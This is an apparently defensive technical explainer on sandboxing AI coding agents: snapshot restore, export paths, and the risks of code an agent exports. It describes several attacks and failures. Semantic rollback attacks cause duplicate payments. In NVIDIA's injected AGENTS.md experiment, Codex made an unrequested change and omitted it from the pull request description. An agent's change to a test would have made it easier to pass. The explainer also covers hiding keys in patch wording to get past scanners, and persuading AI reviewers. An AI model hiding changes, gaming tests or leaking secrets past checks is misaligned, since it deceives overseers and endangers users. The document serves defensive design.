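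NVIDIA combines both methods in NemoClaw, its software for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Backup and Restore Workspace Files* explains that snapshots for one supported agent leave out its login files and a file of hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points. NemoClaw recreates the credentials from information on the host when it rebuilds the sandbox. It does not save while the agent is working on a task, and it rejects unsafe links.

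Old snapshots may predate such rules. NVIDIA's *Create and Restore Snapshots* describes how NemoClaw handles this for another agent, OpenClaw, whose snapshots omit the keys that identify a device. If an older snapshot still contains the files that connect a sandbox to its gateway, NemoClaw keeps the new sandbox's versions. It also gives current connection settings priority over saved ones.

### Machines with the same random numbers

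Computers usually produce random numbers by repeatedly transforming a stored value, the generator's state, so two generators with the same state produce the same numbers. For example, a toy generator might multiply its state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If the saved state is 7, every restored copy produces 6, then 1, then 8. Real generators are much harder to predict from outside, but copying their state has the same effect. According to LWN, a Linux news site, a restored machine repeats the earlier sequence until new entropy, meaning unpredictable input such as the timing of hardware events, changes the state.

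Suppose 1,000 jobs start from one memory snapshot and each saves its test report to shared storage under a random name. If the names come from a random number generator that was already running in the snapshot, the reports all get the same name and overwrite one another. If the test runner uses such a generator to shuffle the tests, all 1,000 jobs run them in the same order, and a bug that appears only in a different order goes undetected. The risks are greater with encryption, because two machines may create the same secret key or reuse a nonce, a number that must be different for each encrypted message.

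Linux can now refresh its own random number generator after a restore. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier that the virtualization software places in the virtual machine's memory. The identifier changes when someone restores or clones the machine, but not when the machine pauses, restarts or moves to another host while running. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, Firecracker writes a new identifier upon a restore and notifies the guest's kernel, which immediately mixes the identifier into its generator. Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on most PC-type systems.

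The processors resume shortly before the kernel refreshes its random number generator. Until the refresh, Linux still mixes in timer readings and, where available, output from the processor's hardware generator, so its output is unlikely to repeat exactly. Firecracker's developers were not certain that this is enough for security and advise operators to assume that it is not. Since version 6.8, Linux has sent a notification when the refresh is complete, and a program can wait for it before creating a key.

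The kernel's generator is only part of the duplicated state.

| Saved state | After a restore | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's generator | Linux 5.18 or later refreshes it after a short gap | Wait for the kernel's announcement before creating keys |
| A file that stores random input for the next startup | Every copy has the same file | Delete it before taking the snapshot |
| The boot ID, a random label for one startup of the system | Every copy has the same label | Put another file in its place if programs rely on it |
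| A program's own generator | Every copy continues from the same state | Start the program after the restore, or make it refresh its generator |
| Existing identifiers and tokens | Every copy has the same ones | Create new ones after the restore |

There is no general fix for random number generators inside programs, so Firecracker recommends not using them before the snapshot. AWS tells customers to create identifiers, secrets and random values after a microVM starts, and provides a startup step for resetting any that already exist. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works safely with snapshots.

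Newer software makes it easier for programs to detect a restore themselves. Firecracker version 1.15 added a virtual device called VMClock, with a counter that changes on every restore. In *docs*, an early-2026 addition to Firecracker's documentation, Chalios explains that the counter has its new value as soon as the processors resume, so a program that checks it can detect the restore immediately. Chalios also warns that Firecracker still copies identifiers, cached random numbers and tokens to every restored machine. The main Linux kernel source now supports the counter, but each program still has to check it and replace its own duplicated values.

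### Actions that a restore does not undo

A restore resets the sandbox, but it doesn't undo messages the agent sent or payments it made. If the restore also resets the agent's conversation to a point before such an action, the agent has no record of the action and may repeat it. In the example job, the agent might email the project's maintainer that the patch is ready and then crash. After a restore to a point before the email, it would send another.

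In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call attacks that exploit this problem "semantic rollback attacks". In their main example, an agent sends Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a faulty answer that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the state from before the payment, and the agent pays again.

Banks and other services often guard against repeated requests by ignoring any request whose unique reference they have seen before. This works when a conventional program sends the same request twice. But a language model writes the request again after the restore, and in the example it generates a new reference, so the bank treats the second payment as new. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the result.

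Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code running on the language model Qwen3-32B. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. They also simulated a dishonest employee who obtained a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, used it, rewound the agent and applied the approval to another customer. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The tests were small and placed the saved state just before the critical action, so they show that the attack works but not how often such duplicates happen by accident. The researchers also found user reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails and charges.

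Restoring a snapshot can cause problems even when it captures everything inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues ran 347 recorded tasks on each of five agent systems and restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run. E2B, which saves memory and files together, had no missing or inconsistent state inside the sandbox. In 55 of its 347 runs, however, something outside the sandbox that the task depended on had changed since the snapshot. Across all five systems, a restore erased the record of a lasting outside action in only 40 of 1,735 runs. The tasks rarely involved such actions, so this figure probably understates the risk for agents that send messages or make purchases.

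Changing whether an agent records an action before or after taking it doesn't help much either. If the agent crashes between the two steps, acting first can lead to a repeated payment, and recording first can lead to a payment that never happens. Wu and colleagues forced a crash at that point in 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to online resources. Acting first went wrong in 90 of them, and recording first in 93.

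A better remedy is to keep the record where a restore can't reset it. In the example job, the control plane could assign the email a fixed reference before the agent sends it, and the mail service could refuse to send a second email with that reference. The agent must not be able to choose a new reference after a restore. The server should also keep its own list of single-use approvals that have been used.

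Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible system, ACRFence, which would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent repeated a payment, ACRFence would return the original response without paying again. It would block a payment to a different recipient until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. They have not built the system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a request or be manipulated. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It argues that a restore should never give an agent more authority than it had before.

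Planarian, the rollback system described earlier, can undo changes to SQL databases, though not to other services. It routes the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database. The proxy saves the affected rows before a change and records which rows the change touched. On rollback, it restores the old values and deletes any added rows, working backward from the latest change. It rejects requests it cannot make reversible. In Guo and colleagues' test with 50 database tasks, the proxy and the local snapshots together added 3% to the total time.

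The prototype assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague updated a row after the agent did, restoring the old value could erase the colleague's work. Planarian also can't reverse the consequences of a change that somebody has already acted on, such as an order that a warehouse has shipped. For emails and many payments, it is more realistic to prevent a duplicate than to undo the original.

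### What to record with each snapshot

An operator can avoid many of these problems only by knowing where a snapshot came from. Four facts matter most.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Parent image | Python base image, version 14 | If version 14 proves to be malicious, the operator can find and delete every snapshot that descends from it |
| Creator | The control plane, a named employee or the agent in job 812 | The operator can decide whether to trust the snapshot and whom to ask about it |
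| Time | 3 March, 14:05 | The operator can identify snapshots that predate a security fix or include a package that was briefly malicious |
| Whether agent code had run | Yes | The control plane can refuse to use the snapshot as a base image |

The last record has to carry over from parent to child. Once an agent has run in a workspace, any snapshot of that workspace counts as used, and so does every later snapshot that descends from it, even if no agent ran in between. A "no" in this record doesn't prove that a snapshot is safe, because a package from the setup step may still be malicious.

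Existing tools keep some of this information. Planarian's snapshot record includes the parent, the time, a name and a description of earlier results, but no creator. NemoClaw's snapshot list shows a version number, name, time and storage location. The time is useful even without an attack because, as Vercel's *Snapshot and Restore* points out, yesterday's snapshot restores yesterday's code, packages and settings. Operators can discard snapshots when the project changes or run the setup steps again after a restore.

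The control plane should write these records and store them where the agent cannot change them. TanStack's *Let the Agent Save and Fork* describes tools that let an agent save snapshots and choose their labels, so a label such as "clean" is not evidence that the workspace was clean. Each record should also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the snapshot's contents, so the control plane can detect later changes. TanStack's toolkit already stops a restore if the stored files have changed. If a snapshot has no such record, it is safest to assume that agent code has run in it.

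## How should results leave the workspace?

If nothing escaped the sandbox and the network was closed, a job's only lasting effects come from what it exported. A permissive export path therefore undoes much of the benefit of destroying the sandbox.

Even a small artifact can carry an error, a secret or an instruction. In the example job, the patch might contain a date function that is right only for 31 January. The test report might contain an access key, because failing programs often print their settings. Either file might also contain a prompt injection, a sentence that the next agent to read it follows as an instruction. GitHub warns in *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the security design of its agent automation, that a manipulated agent could encode secrets in issues, pull requests and comments, which are also where its legitimate results go. An agent with no secrets could still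 flood a project with pointless pull requests.

### Six designs, from widest to narrowest

| Design | What can leave | When the operator can first check it |
|---|---|---|
| Host folder mounted in the sandbox | Any change to any file in the folder | After it has reached the host |
| Copy of the whole workspace | Every file in the workspace | Before anyone opens or restores the copy |
| Push limited to one branch | Committed files, with their history | Often only after the push |
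| Patch | Changed lines and new files | Before applying it |
| Declared output folder | Files that the job put in that folder | Before passing them on |
| Fixed-format record | Values for fields defined in advance | Before storing it |

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a "direct mount" mode for its microVM sandboxes, in which the agent works on the developer's own project folder. The agent's changes appear on the host immediately, so deleting the microVM doesn't undo them. Some files in the folder also run code during ordinary work. Git runs scripts called hooks when a developer commits or pushes, and an editor may start tasks when someone opens the project. The hooks are in Git's own folder, so the usual command for viewing changes doesn't show them. Docker advises developers to treat the project folder like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

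A mount can even let the agent change files outside the mounted folder. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to one elsewhere on the host, editing it in the workspace changes both. Docker's file access rules do not prevent this because they check only the path in the workspace.

Copying the workspace at the end of the job, as TanStack's toolkit does, at least provides an opportunity to check the results. But the copy can include thousands of files unrelated to the task, and a reviewer has no short list of what changed.

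A push to a Git branch includes only what the agent committed, so it usually leaves temporary files and installed packages behind. But it also includes the commit history, so if the agent commits an access key and deletes it in the next commit, the key is still in the branch even though it isn't in the final files. Limiting the push to one branch keeps the agent from overwriting the main version of the project, but it doesn't limit what the branch contains.

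If results leave as a patch, the control plane can examine every path and changed line before anything reaches the repository. A patch does not include Git's own folder, so hooks planted there stay behind. A patch can still create scripts and symbolic links and change the files that control how the project is built.

A declared output folder suits results other than source code changes, such as a chart or a built package. It can hold far more data than a patch, but its files do not replace anything in the project unless somebody puts them there.

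The most restrictive design exports only a record whose fields and permitted values the operator defines before the job. For the date repair, the record might contain a status of "pass" or "fail" and the number of tests. GitHub's agent automation lets a developer define such a record, limit a field to a list of values or a maximum length, and reject undefined fields. A free-text comment field would weaken the restriction, since 500 characters are enough for a key or an instruction.

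### Collecting results without giving the sandbox a key

Either a program in the sandbox sends the results out, which requires permission to write to an outside system, or the control plane collects them from outside the sandbox.

Some services give the sandbox a credential for sending results out. In E2B's *Git integration*, developers pass a username and an access token to the Git commands that need them. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes a more careful approach, in which the agent service gives each sandbox its own GitHub token, valid for one hour. Ellipsis calls the token's scope "the agent's blast radius", and developers can narrow it to read-only access.

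A short token lifetime limits the damage, but any program in the sandbox can still use the token while it is valid. Checks on the export path work only if results have to take that path. In the example job, a malicious date library that found a token with write access could bypass the checks and push its own changes, or send the token to somebody else.

In Docker's "clone mode", the agent can read the developer's repository but not change it, and edits a private copy instead. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* explains that the developer then fetches the agent's branch from the sandbox. Fetching downloads the commits, but the developer's working files stay the same until the developer checks out or merges the branch. The sandbox needs no credential for any of this. However, the agent can read every file in the repository folder, including untracked files with passwords, so a secret can still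 end up in a commit.

Another solution is a proxy that holds the credential outside the sandbox and attaches it to permitted requests. The proxy can also block requests that already carry a valid credential. In NVIDIA's tutorial for its sandbox software, the user gives the agent a working GitHub token and asks it to push. The proxy stops the request before it reaches GitHub's server because the default policy allows only reading from GitHub.

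A proxy prevents theft of a credential more reliably than it prevents misuse. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can pass signing requests to a program on the host that holds the developer's private keys. The keys never enter the sandbox, but any process there can use that program to sign something or log in somewhere.

Collecting results from outside the workspace is also risky, because a privileged program has to handle files that a hostile agent may have prepared. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes this threat, in which an agent could plant a folder that looks like a different repository, or Git settings meant to make the privileged program run a command. To defend against this, GitHub first checks a list of repositories that it recorded before the agent started. If it has to search the workspace, it reads a single setting in a way that runs no other programs,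 and it checks the repository against the allowed list before pushing. GitHub acknowledges that a planted setting can still redirect an allowed operation to a folder the agent chooses.

The control plane should also stop every process in the sandbox before collecting files. Otherwise, a background process could replace a file between checking and copying.

### GitHub's safe outputs, step by step

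GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents automatically, for example whenever someone reports a bug. With its "safe outputs" feature, the agent has no permission to write to the repository. It files requests for changes, and a separate stage with its own permissions checks them and carries them out.

1. *Declare.* A developer lists the kinds of change the agent may request, such as one pull request or three comments. A compiler turns this list into separate stages and gives each one only the permissions it needs.
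2. *Run.* The agent works in a container behind a firewall, with a token that can only read from GitHub. The keys for the language model and for other tools are in separate containers.
3. *Request.* To propose a pull request, the agent calls a tool. A small program called the gateway checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as a line to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
4. *Transfer.* The agent's stage uploads the file to GitHub's artifact storage. The specification rules out shared folders, network connections and environment variables for this purpose because they lack the storage service's access control, logging and evidence of tampering.
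5. *Inspect.* According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a further stage looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in the output and the patch, and can block them.
6. *Validate.* The stage with write permission checks the format of each request, counts the requests, cleans the text, and confirms that the target repository is on the allowed list. A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub's programming interface.
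7. *Apply.* That stage makes the changes that passed.

If the limit is three issues and the agent requests four, GitHub rejects all four, because creating only the first three could leave the project in an inconsistent state.

The cleaning step mainly targets hidden instructions. It removes invisible characters and comments that a web page would not display, because a later agent could read them but a person would not see them. It also disables commands and most mentions of user names, so that the text can't set off other automated tools or notify strangers. It allows web links to any domain unless a developer supplies a list to restrict them. This leaves a gap, because a link's address can contain stolen data.

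GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how an agent's commits become a pull request. The system exports the commits as a patch covering everything since the original version of the repository. The stage with write permission gets its own copy of the repository, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request. If other people's changes conflict with the patch, this stage applies the patch to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. The pull request is a draft by default, and the agent can't override that setting.

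By default, GitHub blocks patches that change lists of required packages, automated build settings, instruction files for agents, or any top-level folder whose name begins with a dot. It also blocks changes to the README, because agents often read it as background. A developer can instead have such patches turned into issues for human review.

Withholding the permission is the most dependable part of this design because it doesn't rely on recognizing an attack. The inspection stages are less certain. GitHub rates its pattern-based search for secrets as "medium" because unfamiliar formats can evade it, and it acknowledges that an agent may produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit. These ratings are GitHub's design judgments, not measured success rates. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a companion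 feature that limits which issues and comments the agent can see, based on who wrote or approved them.

### How three current products deliver results

| Product | What leaves the sandbox | Where it is before anyone reviews it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex cloud | An answer and a list of changed lines | In the Codex interface | The user decides whether to open a pull request |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Commits and a draft pull request | In the GitHub repository | One branch, and a person has to merge |
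| Claude Code on the web | Commits | In the GitHub repository | No tags or branch deletions, but no fixed branch |

Codex comes closest to the patch design. OpenAI says that when the agent finishes, the user can ask follow-up questions, turn the changes into a pull request, or copy them for local testing. At that point, a secret in the patch is visible to the user but not to everyone who can read the repository.

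GitHub's product, formerly called the Copilot coding agent, puts its work in the repository first and relies on restrictions there. The agent can't run Git's push command itself, so it asks the service to push. It also can't mark its pull request as ready, approve it or merge it. The person who requested the work can't approve it either, which matters in projects that require an approval from someone other than the author. By default, the project's automated workflows don't run on the new code until someone with write access allows it. The agent scans its code for vulnerabilities and secrets and checks new packages against a database of known malware, although customers can turn these scans off. Each commit has a signature and a link to the session log.

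Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's service for running its coding agent on remote machines, also delivers work through Git. Anthropic says the agent pushes its changes to a new branch, and the user can then review them and create a pull request. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds them to permitted requests.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the service, described this proxy as performing checks such as ensuring that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, and does not limit which branches a push can update. Customers who need that limit have to set up branch protection on GitHub. An operator relying on the 2025 description could leave the main branch open to unreviewed changes.

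The service's review screen also omits some changes. Before the agent's first push, the screen lists the agent's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, such as an automatic formatter. After a push, it lists the pushed commits but not later changes. Anthropic recommends asking the agent to commit and push a missing change, so the complete list may be available only once the code is in the repository.

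Claude Code's optional auto-fix feature opens a second export path. The agent watches a pull request, pushes fixes when a test fails or a reviewer comments, and may reply to reviewers from the user's account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger other tools that act on comments, including tools that change a company's live systems.

### Mechanical checks and the faults they prevent

A program can check many properties of an artifact without understanding its contents.

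| Check | Example | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed paths | Only files in the source folder | A bug fix also changes the build settings |
| Allowed file types | Only PNG and JPEG images | A script leaves as part of a set of charts |
| Size limit | 1,024 KB per patch, GitHub's default | The agent exports a database by mistake |
| Count limit | 100 files per patch and one pull request per run, also defaults | The agent buries reviewers in changes |
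| No links | Refuse symbolic links, and files with more than one name | The collector follows a link and exports a private file from the host |
| No paths outside the target folder | Refuse absolute paths and names that lead to a parent folder | Unpacking the results overwrites a file elsewhere on the host |
| Secret scanning | Search for the formats of common access keys | A test report includes a password |
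| Hash recorded outside the sandbox | The control plane stores a fingerprint of each file | Somebody replaces the file after the check |

Path checks are easy to get wrong because the same path can be written in several ways. GitHub's specification therefore requires the software to convert every path, including those with encoded characters, to a standard form before comparing it with a list. Exceptions need the same care, because one for "pyproject.toml", a Python settings file, applies to every file of that name in the project, whereas one for "/pyproject.toml" applies only to the file in the top folder.

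A list of allowed files is stronger than a list of forbidden ones because new kinds of dangerous file appear regularly, and an allowed list blocks them without anyone having to anticipate them. GitHub offers both lists and applies them independently, so a patch to a protected file must match the allowed list and the developer must also lift the protection.

Checking a file's type only by its extension is weak, because a script named "chart.png" would pass. For images, the control plane can open the file and save it again in the same format. This step fails if the file isn't an image, and it removes most extra data attached to a real one.

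Secret scanning is most reliable for values the operator already knows, because the scanner can search for the exact text. The scanner may miss a key that the agent has reversed, split over several lines or encoded. Keeping the key out of the sandbox, as Codex does by removing secrets before the agent starts, protects against all three cases.

A hash is useful only if the control plane computes it after the agent has stopped. If the agent supplies both the file and the hash, a match shows only that the two belong together. The hash is meant to ensure that the reviewer, the scanner and the repository all receive the same version of the file. It does not show whether the file is safe.

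### The date repair on its way out

Suppose the operator of the example job allows changes only in the source folder, limits the patch to 10 kilobytes, and accepts the test result only as a fixed-format record.

1. The agent reports that it has finished. The control plane stops all processes in the sandbox.
2. The control plane compares the workspace with the original repository from outside and creates the patch itself. It finds changes to the date function, to one of the tests, and to the list of required packages, where the agent has added the date library.
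3. The path check stops the patch. The test is outside the source folder, and so is the package list. The control plane sends both changes to a person as separate questions.
4. The person accepts the new package, because the project does need the library, and rejects the change to the test, which would have made it easier to pass.
5. The control plane checks the remaining patch for size, links and outside paths, scans it for secrets, and records its hash.
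6. The control plane starts a new sandbox from the base image, installs the approved library, applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs the original tests. It records "pass" or "fail" based on whether the test program succeeds.
7. A person reads the patch. If the person accepts it, the control plane compares the hash once more and adds the patch to the project.
8. The control plane destroys both sandboxes.

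The second test run is worthwhile because the first result came from a machine that the agent controlled. An altered test program may have reported that all tests passed, as in the earlier example of the malicious library. The patch is still untrusted in the new sandbox, and its code could interfere with the tests there, so the new result is better evidence but not proof.

Of these steps, only the human review might catch an error such as a function that returns the right answer only for 31 January. The function is in an allowed file, is small, contains no secrets and passes the original test. Getting such code out safely is a separate problem from what it can do once the project has accepted it.

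### 80,000 bits or one bit

An artifact's size limits how much hidden content it can carry. A 10-kilobyte patch can carry at most about 80,000 bits. A pass-or-fail result can carry at most one bit, because it has only two possible values.

A typical strong encryption key has 256 bits, so a 10-kilobyte patch has room for 312 of them. In practice it can hold fewer, because most of the text has to look like a plausible repair. But an agent can hide a key without writing a suspicious string of characters. If it chooses between two equally natural variable names, the choice conveys one bit to someone who knows the encoding. The patch has about 250 lines of 40 characters, so one such choice per line would carry 250 bits, almost the whole key, and a secret scanner would find nothing.

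A pass-or-fail result carries one bit, so hostile code would need 256 jobs to leak a 256-bit key. The code would need access to the key in every job, control over each result, and an accomplice who could see the results in order. Such an attack is difficult but possible against an operator that runs 1,000 similar jobs a day, since 1,000 bits are enough for three complete keys. The operator can prevent it by keeping the key away from the jobs or restricting who can see individual results.

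Small fields in a record also add up. A test count between 0 and 999 adds about 10 bits. The running time in seconds adds almost 12 more if a job can last up to 59 minutes, because the agent can choose when to finish.

A one-bit result is too small to hold a malicious program or an instruction for another agent, though it can still be wrong. It may be all the operator needs from a job that only measures something, such as whether a model can solve a given problem. The date repair has to export code, so its patch needs thousands of bits, but its test report doesn't. If the control plane records the test result itself, replacing the agent's free-text report, the patch is the only large output in which anything could be hidden.

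## What can exported code still do outside the sandbox?

Destroying the sandbox does not remove a patch that the project has already accepted. The patch still runs on developers' laptops, on build servers and in the finished product. These environments often have access keys, private data and network connections that the operator kept out of the sandbox, so a malicious patch may be able to steal keys or data that it couldn't reach during the job.

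### Four ways an accepted file acts later

Development tools run some project files automatically. A patch doesn't include Git's own hooks, but it can include editor tasks, build scripts and hooks for coding agents, because these are ordinary project files. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) used such files. One of its commits changed six files. Five of them existed only to start the sixth, which held the harmful program, and each used a legitimate automatic-start feature of a different tool. With some of these tools, opening the project was enough to start the program.

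Instruction files such as AGENTS.md influence the next agent that opens the repository. If an agent adds a line telling others to skip a security check, agents in later jobs will read that line even though each job starts in a new sandbox, because the control plane copies the repository into each new sandbox.

A new dependency brings in outside code. The date repair adds only one line to the project's package list, but installing the project then brings in the whole date library and everything it requires. Sometimes the package doesn't exist. *YUL* (2026), a paper on checking the packages that agents choose, cites an earlier experiment with 16 language models in which at least 5.2% of recommended packages were invented. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for somebody to install the package.

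Real packages carry risks too. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared package versions that agents and people had chosen in pull requests. It found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the agents' choices and 1.6% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. Of these, 36.8% required upgrading to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 12.9% of the people's. Attackers can also publish malicious versions of trusted packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD.

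Finally, ordinary-looking source code can carry a defect or a backdoor into production. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of 105 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. The tasks are probably harder than everyday work, because human programmers had made mistakes at the same points. Nobody had told these agents to do harm, but a deliberate backdoor can look like one of their mistakes.

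### Why NVIDIA blocks changes to configuration files

NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance lets an agent write freely in its workspace, with one exception. The agent may not change the configuration files of agent tools, wherever they are. NVIDIA gives several reasons:

- These files can contain commands, both in hooks and in settings that start the helper programs that give an agent extra tools.
- The commands often run outside the sandbox, because many products confine only what the agent types into a terminal.
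- Instruction files influence an agent's behavior long after the session that changed them. Project settings may also list which commands an agent may use, so an agent that edits them could widen its own permissions.
- A malicious hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

Under this rule, the user has to make the change by hand, and approving the agent's request is not enough. NVIDIA warns in the same guidance that people who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. If the date repair required a new line in AGENTS.md, the agent could suggest the wording and a person would type it in. Most projects rarely change these files, so this is probably little extra work.

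In July 2026, NVIDIA added that removing an agent's ability to run commands doesn't prevent the code it writes from running, since a different program may run the file later. It advises operators never to let an agent write to a location from which something else runs code.

An experiment by the same team suggests that the block has to cover every program in the sandbox, including the ones the agent installs. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a small project that depended on a malicious library the team had written. Codex worked on the project with its internet access off. During the build, the library created an instruction file, and Codex followed it. Codex made a change the user had not requested and left it out of the pull request's description. A comment in the code also led the model that summarized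 the pull request to omit the change.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that it did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious library can already run its own code. In the experiment, the library was part of the program and would have reached users anyway. The attack matters more if the malicious package is only a development tool, such as a test runner. Such a tool is normally deleted with the sandbox, but it could use this attack to make the agent write its change into the product.

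### Refusing sensitive paths

GitHub's default export rules would have stopped the Miasma commit because they block changes to package lists and to top-level folders whose names begin with a dot. Such rules take little effort to apply and don't require anyone to recognize the contents as malicious.

Path rules would not reliably have stopped the attack in NVIDIA's experiment. The instruction file could have stayed in the sandbox while an ordinary source file carried the unwanted change out. Path rules cannot stop a defect in a file that the agent was supposed to edit.

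Operators also can't refuse every new package, so dependency changes need their own check. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* counted 53,277 such changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents. The tool in *YUL* blocks invented packages and outdated versions before the agent's software writes them to the package list, whichever model is in use. It would not have blocked the TanStack packages, which had genuine names and were brand new. NVIDIA recommends installing only from validated package sources and fixing the exact version of each package. A fixed version protects the project from a later malicious release, provided the chosen version is safe.

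### What human reviewers notice

A person can ask whether a change makes sense for the task. If the date repair opened a network connection, a path rule would allow it, but an attentive reviewer would ask why a calendar function needs network access.

Reviewers often miss security problems in AI-generated code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, and only two developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. The other 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers in open-source projects often missed recurring weaknesses in the security patches they merged and rejected other patches over minor issues.

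People say they are more cautious when they know an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% who would block a person's.

Experiments give less reason for confidence in code review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. Participants spent more time on the labeled passages, up to 60% more when the code was complex, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough review. The study did not measure how many faults they found. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and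 colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. The AI label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Scanners and AI reviewers

Conventional scanners search code for known patterns of error without running it. They are fast, but they miss most flaws that nobody has written a rule for. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) ran nine free tools with their standard settings on 31 planted defects, and together they detected eight. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested two leading scanners on 217 publicly disclosed flaws in agent software, and they found 68 (31.3%). Scanners also raise false alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), two scanners' verdicts matched those of human experts on only 65% and 61% of code samples.

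Scanners do better when developers write down their project's own rules, but this has to be done for each project. One project in *Fixed or Deleted?* had a build setting that forbids a risky class of code, so the build rejects violations.

Language models find many flaws that scanners miss. *Broken by Default* (2026) collected AI-written code with flaws that a mathematical checker had proved real. The scanner CodeQL found none of 90. The models that had written the code identified 70 of 89 when they reviewed it for vulnerabilities. However, all the samples were vulnerable, so the test could not measure how often a model would wrongly flag safe code.

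AI reviewers have improved quickly. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 174 pull requests that had introduced known bugs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 other pull requests. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5's reviews cost an average of $2.97 each. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

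Those bugs were accidental, but attackers can also plant flaws deliberately. For *CyberDual* (2026), Yang, Lee and colleagues had AI attackers hide 1,088 working vulnerabilities in changes to 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Each of three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of them, but missed 17% to 24% when the attacker spread a flaw over a long series of real changes. Fewer than 3% of all the attacks got past all three, so using several reviewers helps. However, the reviewers knew what class of flaw to look for, and the researchers did not measure how many good changes they would have rejected.

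An AI reviewer also reads text the attacker wrote. NVIDIA's assessments found that attackers can persuade a judging model to accept harmful actions, and the comment in the Codex experiment similarly misled a summarizing model. So although a model's approval is useful evidence, it should not be able to override a path rule or grant a permission.

### Rebuilding the code and testing it without credentials

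If an agent exports a finished program, reviewing the source code is not enough, because the program may contain code that isn't in the source. The control plane can avoid this by discarding the agent's build and rebuilding the program from the reviewed source in a fresh sandbox. The rebuild removes the effects of an altered compiler or a forgotten file on the agent's machine. It also exposes missing dependencies, such as a date library that nobody added to the package list.

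The best-known example of why rebuilding helps is the backdoor that an attacker put into xz Utils, a set of compression tools, in 2024. As Yang, Lee and colleagues recount, the build script that activated it was only in the release files, so a package built directly from the repository would not have triggered it. An engineer investigating slow logins found the backdoor by chance, after it had reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions.

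Rebuilding faithfully reproduces any flaw in the source code. It also installs the same malicious dependency again if the package list names one.

The project's tests and build scripts run the new code, so they should run where there is nothing to steal. NVD reports, for example, that the TanStack attacker took a publishing token from a build machine's memory and used it to publish malware under the project's trusted identity. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this put the credentials of people who used the packages at risk.

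In the example job, the second sandbox would have no publishing token and no access to other repositories. A separate machine that never runs the tests would hold the token and publish the approved package. This limits what hostile code can do during the checks, but it doesn't detect the code. A backdoor that stays inactive during testing will still reach production, where it may have access to real credentials.

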